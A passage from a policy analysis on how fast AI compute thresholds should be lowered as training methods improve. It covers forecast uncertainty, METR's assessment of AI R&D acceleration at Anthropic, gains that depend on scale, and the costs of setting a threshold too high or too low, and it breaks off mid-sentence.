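The ten-million-fold figure assumes that if G is 50 this year, it will also be 50 for the next four years. But Ho was describing the pace of progress in early 2026, and that pace might last one year without lasting five. If each year's factor were instead drawn independently from the same interval, high and low years would partly cancel, and the five-year range would shrink to about 1,300-fold. For the 2024 interval, the same change shrinks the range from 210-fold to 11-fold. The width of the range therefore depends heavily on whether the uncertainty is about the long-run average or about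 individual years.

### Separating the average rate from yearly shocks

Both kinds of uncertainty are present in practice, and they are easy to combine on a logarithmic scale. Let r be the regulator's estimate of the average efficiency gain, in orders of magnitude per year. After t years, the regulator's error has two parts. The first is the error in r multiplied by t, as in the earlier examples. The second is the sum of each year's deviation from the true average, and these deviations tend to partly cancel because some are positive and some are negative.

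Let s_r be the standard deviation of the regulator's uncertainty about the average, and s_e the standard deviation of a single year's shock. If the shocks are independent of one another and of the error in r, their variances add:

variance after t years = t^2 × s_r^2 + t × s_e^2

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. The contribution from the average rate grows in proportion to t, and the contribution from the shocks grows with the square root of t.

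s_r comes from the 2024 interval, which runs from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 5.3 a year. In orders of magnitude per year, that is 0.26 to 0.72, a width of 0.46. A 95% interval on a bell curve spans 3.92 standard deviations, so s_r is about 0.118. The middle of the interval on this scale is 0.49, or a factor of 3.1 a year. This is a little above the paper's estimate of 2.7 because the interval is not symmetric around that estimate on this scale.

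Nobody has published a value for s_e. The table uses 0.2 for illustration. If the long-run average efficiency gain is 3.1, this value puts the gain between 2.0 and 4.9 in about two years out of three.

| Years | From the average rate | From yearly shocks | Combined | 95% range: threshold off by up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 2.9 times |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 5.3 times |
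| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 9.3 times |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 16 times |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 28 times |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.63 | 1.34 | 420 times |

The middle three columns are standard deviations in orders of magnitude, and the last column applies in both directions. After five years, the correct threshold lies between about 1.3 × 10^21 and 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, an 800-fold range.

In the first year or two, most of the uncertainty comes from the yearly shocks. A regulator who measured a twofold efficiency gain in the first year would have little reason to abandon an estimate of 3.1, because an ordinary slow year would look the same. Uncertainty about the average rate contributes as much as the shocks after s_e^2 ÷ s_r^2 years, which is 2.9 here, and its share keeps growing after that.

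With a wider interval, the shocks add little uncertainty. Ho's 2026 interval implies an s_r of about 0.55, which alone gives a standard deviation of 2.73 orders of magnitude after five years. Adding the shocks raises this to 2.76. A regulator who accepts that interval would therefore gain far more from a better estimate of the average than from a better model of year-to-year variation.

### How a similar formula performed on past technologies

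The history of efficiency gains in AI is too short to test the formula, but other technologies have longer records. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies whose costs had fallen, among them transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals and beer. They assumed that the logarithm of each technology's cost falls by a steady average amount plus a random shock each year. A forecaster estimates the average from the past m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then proportional to

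τ + τ^2/m

This is the same formula with the added assumption that past shocks are the only source of error in the estimated average, so s_r equals s_e divided by the square root of m. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ^2/m term comes from the error in the estimated average.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from each possible past date, using only the previous five yearly changes. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate given by the formula, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The formula fitted well once Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, so that one year of fast progress tends to follow another.

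This suggests that the table above somewhat understates the uncertainty in a future compute threshold. Doubling the variance from the shocks raises the five-year standard deviation from 0.74 to 0.86 and widens the 95% range from a factor of 28 in either direction to a factor of about 50.

The illustrative s_e may also be too small. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also vary more from year to year. They fitted two curves to this relationship, which give an s_e of 0.24 or 0.38 at an improvement of 3.1-fold a year. Both values are extrapolations, since the fastest-improving technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved only 2.3-fold a year. Its shocks were 0.36 orders of magnitude, larger than those for computer hardware (0.10 for transistors and 0.17 for memory chips). If s_e is 0.38, the five-year standard deviation is 1.03, and the correct threshold could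 be more than a hundred times higher or lower than the regulator expects.

The comparison is limited because Farmer and Lafond had actual prices, while researchers have to use incomplete records to infer the least compute that achieves a capability. That adds an error the formula doesn't include. If past shocks of 0.2 were the only source of uncertainty about the average, the eleven years of data behind the 2024 estimate should have produced an s_r of 0.06, about half the actual figure. The test may also make the formula look more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop.

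A regulator could tie the cuts to something other than the calendar, such as the total compute that developers have used so far. The nearest evidence on whether this would help comes from experience curves, which predict costs from cumulative production instead of from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches on past data and found experience curves only slightly more accurate. In the vast majority of cases, both methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Training methods may not behave like manufactured goods, but this result suggests that a different index would probably not remove most of the uncertainty.

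### Averaging thresholds or averaging efficiency gains

Officials who agree on the range can still derive different schedules from it. Suppose they consider annual factors of two and three equally likely. After five years, the compute needed for the capability will have fallen either 32-fold or 243-fold, so the correct threshold will be either 3.1 × 10^23 or 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP. One official averages the two thresholds and gets 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Another averages the two efficiency multiples to get 137.5, then divides the original threshold by that and gets 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the first threshold is 2.4 times the second.

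This happens because an ordinary average gives most weight to the largest numbers, which come from slow progress when the officials average thresholds and from fast progress when they average efficiency multiples.

The median avoids this conflict. If half the probability lies above a certain efficiency multiple, half lies below the corresponding threshold, so it makes no difference which of the two the officials work with. With the 2024 interval and no yearly shocks, the median threshold after five years is 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude, the mean exceeds the median by a factor of

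e^((2.303 × σ)^2 / 2)

where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of ten. With σ = 0.59, this is about 2.5. Averaging the possible thresholds therefore gives 8.9 × 10^22, which is 2.5 times the median, and averaging the efficiency multiples gives 1.4 × 10^22, which is 2.5 times below it. The two averages differ by a factor of more than six. Adding the illustrative shocks raises σ to 0.74 and puts each average 4.3 times from the median.

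Wide intervals make both averages useless because σ is squared in the exponent. A bell curve fitted to Ho's 2026 interval gives a median threshold of 10^20 FLOP after five years, but an average threshold of about 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP, thousands of times higher than the starting threshold. Remote cases in which the compute needed for the capability rises every year dominate that average. Such rises can hardly happen, because developers can always go back to an older method. Averaging the efficiency multiples instead gives a threshold of about 3 × 10^11 FLOP, which one A100 can perform in roughly a thousandth of a second.

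Farmer and Lafond forecast median costs for much the same reason. The mean cost depends on the variance, which is hard to estimate, and uncertainty about the average rate makes the mean grow without limit at long horizons.

The median is also the only one of the three that produces a schedule with a fixed annual factor, which is 3.1 on the 2024 interval. A regulator who followed the average threshold would divide by 3.0 in the first year but only by 2.2 in the fifth, and would have to start raising the threshold after about fifteen years. A regulator who followed the average efficiency multiple would divide by 3.2 in the first year and by 4.3 in the fifth. A law that divides by the same g every year therefore amounts to a forecast of the median. The median is the right target only if setting the threshold too low by some factor does as much harm as setting it too high by the same factor.

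## Checking whether the gains follow a constant factor

A schedule that starts with the right factor can still go wrong, because methods may stop improving at that rate. The ranges in the previous section mostly assume that the compute needed for a capability falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with each year somewhat above or below it. But the line can bend or drop suddenly, and its slope may depend on how much compute the capability takes.

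### A change of pace

When G varies from year to year, the level error after t years is the product of the yearly factors divided by the product of the cuts:

level error = (G₁ × G₂ × … × Gₜ) / g^t

Suppose a regulator sets g at three and the true factor, G, is also three for the first two years, so the threshold is correct at the end of year two. If G then rises to nine, the threshold is three times too high in year three and 27 times too high by year five. If G falls to 1.5, the threshold is eight times too low by year five.

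On a logarithmic scale, going from three to nine only doubles the pace, so a threefold cut in compute takes six months instead of a year. Falling from three to 1.5 changes the pace more, lengthening the halving time from 7.6 months to 20.5.

A gradual acceleration is easier to miss. If G starts at three and rises by a fifth every year, the threshold is only 1.2 times too high after two years, which no existing method could detect. It is 6.2 times too high after five years and about 3,700 times too high after ten, because the logarithm of the error grows roughly with the square of time rather than linearly.

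### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a recent change of pace comes from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the company's models are improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up comes from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but did accept free use of Anthropic's models.

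The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the team concluded that the pace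 had roughly doubled, but METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not be surprising.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which a regulator choosing g would most want to see.

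The 1.9 measures how fast capability is growing at one company, not how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability is falling. Converting the first rate to the second takes several assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them.

Cotra (2026) takes the first step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Faster improvement in the methods must therefore account for all of it, so efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra estimates that efficiency is improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If G had been three, it would now be between 16 and 27.

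The table repeats this calculation for several of METR's figures. The calculation assumes that training compute grew fourfold a year both before and after the change, that methods improved threefold a year before it, and that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of the two combined. The last column shows how far too high the threshold would be after three years at the new pace if the regulator kept dividing it by three.

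| Speed-up in capability growth | Basis | Implied G | Times too high after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | All developers | 8.1 | 20 |
| 1.9 | Main analysis | 28 | 820 |
| 2.9 | Highest alternative analysis | 340 | 1.4 million |

This table is not a sound basis for setting a threshold. An annual factor of 340 is hardly credible, and the spread between the rows mostly reflects choices that METR could not settle with the data. The evidence also comes mainly from tasks that a computer can grade, and a method that improves Anthropic's largest models may do little to reduce the compute needed for a weaker model. But even the 1.4 would bring G close to the nine in the earlier example, so a modest acceleration in capability could make a schedule fail.

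### Whether a faster pace would last

A regulator deciding whether to keep the old factor needs to know what changed. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR guesses that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the AI share below half. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company has good reason to buy more when its researchers become more productive. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45, and credits the additional compute separately. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments are separate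 from the runs that produce finished models. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's total compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Another explanation does not involve AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in November 2026 that the pace of OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to explain that speedup. Each company has sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic's speedup may simply have come later. The public data fit this explanation fairly well, but it does not refute the role of AI assistance, because METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not.

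These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning training, its pace might settle at the new level. If AI is speeding up the research, each generation of models could speed up the next, and G would keep rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra also expects the effect to compound, but notes that faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace.

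G could also fall. In the theoretical model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This requires progress in methods to slow too, since it would otherwise make up part of the loss. If methods improved at half the pace on a logarithmic scale, the annual factor would fall from their estimate of 3.5 to about 1.9, and a threshold still divided by 3.5 each year would be 23 times too low after five years. Deliberate restraint might have a similar effect. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down.

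### Sudden jumps

Progress may also come in steps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, conclude that language models have gone through long periods of small refinements, interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

Suppose G and g are both 3 every year, but in year three someone discovers a method that needs a tenth of the compute the usual trend would give. The threshold is then ten times too high for the rest of the schedule. A jump like this has the same effect as an error in the starting level, except that it begins later. The table compares it with the two changes of pace discussed earlier.

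| Year | Tenfold jump in year three | G rises to 9 after year two | G falls to 1.5 after year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | correct | correct |
| 3 | 10 times too high | 3 times too high | 2 times too low |
| 4 | 10 times too high | 9 times too high | 4 times too low |
| 5 | 10 times too high | 27 times too high | 8 times too low |
| 6 | 10 times too high | 81 times too high | 16 times too low |

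A regulator who measures only in year four would find the threshold nine or ten times too high in either of the first two cases, and no measurement is precise enough to tell nine from ten. The regulator therefore couldn't tell whether the gains had jumped once, which requires a single correction, or changed pace, which requires a new g.

Mistaking a one-time jump for a new pace can also make the threshold too low. In the year of the jump, the compute needed falls 30-fold. Suppose the regulator expects this to continue and divides the threshold by 30 every year from year four onward. The threshold is exactly right in year four, because the first oversized cut makes up for the jump. In year five it is ten times too low, and each further cut multiplies the error by ten.

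Anthropic's recent record shows how hard it is to distinguish a single step from a lasting change of pace. *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the company's benchmark scores into time horizons and estimates that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of about 87 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that, with public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's progress took a single step at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, but thinks the scores of newer, unreleased models rule that out.

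*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a mixture also fits the data quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 to 1.69 times the old one. Under the earlier table's assumptions, this would put G between 14 and 17 instead of 28. An unusually large training run can also cause a jump in scores, and that doesn't call for a cut to the threshold.

### Gains that depend on scale

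The calculations so far use the same G for every capability level in a given year. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that G may vary between levels. The researchers trained small language models, with up to 29 million parameters, and measured how much compute each needed to reach a fixed accuracy at predicting text. They removed innovations one at a time to estimate how much each had contributed.

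Most of the innovations the researchers tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network that language researchers used before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate effects would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for things the researchers could not test, such as better datasets, brings the total to about 76. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

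Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. To reach an accuracy that takes a Transformer about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a higher accuracy, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. They estimate that it needed about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. The other innovation whose value grows with scale is the 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers should increase training data as fast as model size.

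They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM gives a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla scaling 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Over eleven years, the total averages a factor of 2.1 a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20-fold over roughly the same period, or about 1.3 a year.

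The extrapolation extends about six orders of magnitude beyond the 10^16 FLOP at which the fitted trends begin. The size of the gains depends heavily on how LSTMs scale, which few people have studied, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The finding that two innovations dominate is more robust, since they still supply most of the gain when the researchers raise or lower the difference in scaling by 25%. The study stops at 2023 and omits reinforcement learning, so it provides little direct evidence about the methods behind the newest models.

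If the result holds, some of the annual progress researchers have measured did not require a cut to the threshold. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. If the advantage over an LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025, a method that compares new models with old ones would record a further tenfold efficiency gain over those seven years. But a developer aiming for a 2018 level of capability would need just as much compute in 2025 as in 2018. A regulator who cut the threshold tenfold in response to the measured gain would set it ten times too low.

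Gundlach and colleagues describe the same problem, saying that the measured rate of improvement depends on the reference model. They find that one sequence of ever-larger Transformers improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't improve compared with a slightly simpler Transformer. A long record of steady gains over an old baseline therefore doesn't establish that the compute needed for today's capabilities will fall at the same rate.

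If new methods save less at small scales, each cut moves the threshold toward levels where the next improvement saves less. The same factor may therefore not suit both 10^25 and 10^22 FLOP, although nobody has tested this inference.

Suppose each year's new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three at 10^25 FLOP, and that factor shrinks by about 21% for every tenfold reduction in compute (it varies with compute to the power 0.1, an exponent chosen only for illustration). By the fifth year, the annual factor has fallen from 3 to 2.1. A threshold that is still divided by three each year is 2.7 times too low after five years and 46 times too low after ten, even though the pace of invention has not slowed.

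Some evidence points the other way. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports large gains among small models, though distillation may explain much of them. And most of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale. If future progress consists mainly of innovations like these, one factor could suit a wide range of thresholds.

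### What the measured gains consist of

A constant factor is more plausible if many small improvements keep arriving than if the gains come from a few sources that could run out. Byrnes argues that, excluding the Transformer, the core learning algorithm has improved by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. Much of the rest of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, techniques for handling longer texts, and engineering that uses chips more fully.

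Engineering that uses more of a chip's available speed saves time and money but doesn't change the number of operations, so it gives no reason to lower a threshold measured in FLOP. These savings are also limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Better data does reduce the compute needed, and according to Epoch AI, data quality might account for most measured software progress. Those gains may be uneven, since they depend on which experts a company can hire and which larger models it can copy.

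Byrnes tests this account on nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat cost about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, so the training cost fell 600-fold. Byrnes roughly divides this into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP count, together by a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7 per year. A regulator who had tried to track GPT-2's capability by dividing a compute threshold by three each year would now have a threshold 55 times too low.

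There are good reasons not to use 1.7 as the value of g. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, says his breakdown is a guess. It also concerns a capability level far below any that would worry a regulator, and Gundlach and colleagues would expect smaller gains at that level anyway. The estimate of 30% a year for core algorithms is not a substitute, because it leaves out data and reinforcement learning. Improvements in those belong in G if they let a developer reach a dangerous capability with less compute, whether or not they are called algorithms.

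Byrnes also suspects that Dario Amodei's estimate of fourfold gains a year counts some progress twice, once as better software and again as more compute. Commenters replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate, with slower progress in the past. Byrnes finds that reading too generous. If the commenters are right, though, the disagreement is about a change of pace, and a seven-year average would be a poor guide to the next five years.

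### Signs that a constant factor no longer fits

Ordinary variation between years can hide a change for a while. Suppose the yearly shock is 0.2 orders of magnitude, as in the previous section's illustration, and the regulator somehow knows that the old average was exactly three. If G falls to 1.5, the first year's gain is 1.5 standard deviations below average, which could easily be chance. After two years the shortfall reaches 2.1 standard deviations, enough to meet the usual statistical standard, but by then the threshold is four times too low. A rise to nine would meet that standard after one year. With the larger shock of 0.38 that Farmer and Lafond's data suggest, detecting the same rise would take three years, and the threshold would by then be 27 times too high.

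On a logarithmic plot of the level error, a jump appears as a step and a change of pace appears as a bend. Seeing a bend requires at least three measurements, and at least two of them must come after the change to distinguish it from a jump.

Regulators can also track the compute needed to reach two capability levels, one close to that of models trained near the original threshold and one well below it. If the compute needed for the higher level falls threefold a year while the compute needed for the lower level falls only 1.5-fold, the gains depend on scale, and the schedule will probably cut too far as the threshold gets lower.

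Another warning sign is a different developer becoming the most efficient. Suppose one company's methods become twice as efficient each year, while another's start out needing ten times as much compute but become four times as efficient each year. The second company overtakes the first after a little over three years, and the yearly factor for the best available method rises from two to four, even though neither company has changed pace. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth rate has risen as Anthropic's share has grown.

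Some signs that G is changing could appear before the efficiency data do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of AI research AI itself performs and how companies divide their compute. A sharp rise in AI's share of the research, or a shift of compute toward experiments, would be a reason to measure G again soon, but neither would give its value. Brinsa reports that Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, while METR estimated the company's progress at about twice the old rate.

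Published figures may also lag behind what companies know. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same report that one leading indicator already implied a factor of 1.97.

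## Weighing a threshold cut too far against one cut too little

A regulator who cuts the threshold at the median rate accepts an even chance of ending up too high or too low. But the two errors harm different people, and one may be much worse than the other. Developers and regulators waste time on harmless models if the threshold is too low, while a threshold that is too high lets someone build a dangerous model without any obligations.

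### What cutting too far costs

The number of models above any fixed threshold is growing quickly even without cuts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306 for 2028.

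Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with a 2030 range of 61 to 528 if investment is much lower or higher. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 was 24, so the two forecasts agree fairly well, but both extrapolate from the same database of notable models. Erben and colleagues give a far wider range for models above 10^25 FLOP, from 25 to 2,007 across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. The low end was soon out of date, since by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 such models and could not rule out 22 more. The high end is about 17 times Kumar and Manning's upper figure for the end of 2026.

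Some of this growth is intended. A correct cut should cover more models as methods improve, because more of them have the capability that worried the legislators. Overshoot adds only the models between the threshold in force and the correct one. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as it had identified above 10^25. If that pattern continued at lower levels, each tenfold cut would roughly triple the number of models covered, and a threshold 7.6 times too low would cover about 2.7 times as many models as the correct one.

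A small staff has to deal with the models above the threshold. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported in July that 36 people worked in the EU's evaluation unit. The European Commission said its AI safety unit had more than 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. If Kumar and Manning's median is right, there are already about two models above 10^25 FLOP for every person in the unit. Cutting the threshold too far can therefore make the public less safe, because inspectors have less time for dangerous models when they also have to review harmless ones.

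A low threshold also hurts smaller developers more than large ones, because compliance takes a bigger share of their budgets. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds for this reason, arguing that without them regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. A threshold that is far too low gradually leads to the same situation.

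*Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for attacks that use small AI models with the compute needed for ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and filtering spam. It concludes that limits tight enough to block the attacks would disrupt many legitimate uses. The paper concerns access to AI computing in general, so it probably overstates the disruption from a rule like the EU's, which covers only general-purpose models.

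Cuts also catch models released years earlier. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP in the year the threshold starts at 10^25. That is a fifth of the compute the best team would need for the capability at that time, so the model doesn't have it. If G is two and the regulator cuts correctly, the threshold falls to 1.25 × 10^24 in year three, and the old model is now above it though it is no more capable.

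Erben and colleagues worry that legislators would have to write development dates into the law to avoid this. The law could hold each model to the threshold in force when its developer trained it, but developers could then keep improving old models under the old threshold. MIRI's draft treaty closes that gap by banning further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, while still letting people use them.

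### What cutting too little costs

Cutting the threshold slightly too little may do little damage, because most developers need more compute than the most efficient team. The largest companies train with far more compute than either the current threshold or the correct one, so the rule still covers them. It mainly misses efficient newcomers and developers who copy larger models.

How much a wrong cut matters depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how easily they could recover. Barnett rates some as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections, but says the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be "almost impossible" to reverse.

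Training such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and developers routinely save many copies during training, so a government could not prove to its rivals that every copy was gone. If regulators missed the training run, they would have to monitor everyone with enough chips to run the model.

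A threshold cut too far is easier to correct than one cut too little. The regulator can raise it, and developers can then train the models they had postponed. This stops the losses from growing, but some remain. Start-ups that closed rarely reopen, and patients who needed a delayed medical tool will have gone without it.

Barnett's argument is strongest for the most dangerous models. If the threshold stands for a lesser capability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, programmers can fix the flaws later and much of the harm is temporary. The fact that a harm would be irreversible also doesn't show how likely it is. Barnett says nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. Someone less worried about catastrophe could agree that nobody can identify that point in advance and still doubt that it is near.

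A lower threshold also won't cover every dangerous model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds all attach duties to training, not inference. A developer who gets better results by letting a finished model work for longer adds nothing to its training compute, so cutting the threshold is a poor way to address that kind of progress.

### The dispute over lowering thresholds

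MIRI accepts that setting a threshold too low would forgo a great deal of value, but it considers setting one too high very dangerous. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. If methods and data stay the same, developers can forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but they cannot reliably forecast what it will be able to do. MIRI compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance and argues for braking hard, so its proposed ban would cover even today's leading models, which it does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense.

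Erben and colleagues call lowering the EU's compute threshold a "last resort". They expect capabilities to spread to models trained with less compute, but would respond mainly with other legal tools, such as the Commission's power under the AI Act to classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. They also argue that society adapts, so a capability that is alarming at first may become less so once defenders have it too. They would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because they think tracking a fixed level of capability this way gets harder as methods improve.

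The Commission's power over individual models reduces the harm from cutting a threshold too little, but only if officials know which models to examine. Adaptation is a good reason to cut more slowly than efficiency gains alone would suggest, but it takes time, and the catastrophes that worry MIRI might happen too fast for it to help.

The case against lowering thresholds also rested on Erben and colleagues' belief that training compute was growing faster than methods were improving. That belief looks weaker now than it did in 2025. They called the measurements highly uncertain and acknowledged that faster efficiency gains could force thresholds down. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Efficiency gains would already be outpacing it if Ho's best guess of tenfold is right, but not if the 2024 estimate of 2.7 is.

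Braking, in MIRI's analogy, delays a driver by a few minutes, while a long ban would forgo benefits every year. The analogy also doesn't indicate how low to set the threshold, since it would support a ban at 10^20 FLOP as well as one at 10^24. MIRI itself doesn't go nearly that low and wants exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. It is also weighing the risk of cutting too far against that of cutting too little, but with a much higher estimate of the harm that cutting too little could do.

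### Thresholds for reports and thresholds for bans

The two sides also have different rules in mind. Erben and colleagues are discussing a law that makes developers notify, test and report, while MIRI is discussing a ban.

| What the threshold triggers | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| A report or a test | Developers do unnecessary paperwork and testing, and regulators have less time for dangerous models | Regulators may learn of a dangerous model late, but can still use their other powers |
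| A ban | Nobody trains models that would have been useful and harmless | Someone can legally train a model that nobody can contain |

Cutting a threshold too far and cutting it too little both do more damage under a ban than under a reporting rule, so a ban doesn't automatically call for a lower threshold. The choice depends on the ratio between the two kinds of damage. Catching a harmless model does fairly little damage under a reporting rule, which favors a low threshold. Under a ban, the world loses the whole model, so a low threshold makes sense only if cutting too little could be disastrous.

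Barnett notes that the paper's recommendations are less useful to governments willing to accept much lower assurance, such as those relying mainly on legal liability or companies' own reports. The argument from irreversibility is therefore weaker for the thresholds now in force in Europe and California than for the one in MIRI's treaty.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Three of them, including MIRI's, specify both a ban and a lower threshold at which licensing or monitoring begins, and in all three the lower threshold is 100 times below the ban. The other two would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and regulate it above 10^25. With a gap that wide, inspectors could see many of the training runs that would become dangerous if methods improved faster than expected.

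Legislators can also reduce the harm from cutting a threshold too far. Transformer favors testing every model above the threshold but restricting only those that fail, so the developer of a harmless model would only have to go through testing. The EU spares some developers by letting them contest the presumption of systemic risk, and California does so with a revenue test. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models. These measures make a deeper cut easier to justify, but a revenue test also exempts the small, efficient developers that a falling threshold is meant to catch.

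### A rule for unequal costs

A regulator who can estimate the ratio between the two harms can calculate how far to depart from the median. The simplest assumption is that each harm grows in proportion to the error in orders of magnitude, so a threshold 100 times too high does twice as much harm as one ten times too high. Let o be the harm from each order of magnitude of overshoot, u the harm from each order of undershoot, and p the chance that the threshold is too high.

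Lowering the threshold by a small amount d, in orders of magnitude, saves u × d if it was too high and adds o × d if it was already too low. The expected change in cost is

(1 − p) × o × d − p × u × d

While this is negative, a further cut is worth making. The regulator should stop when it reaches zero, which happens when

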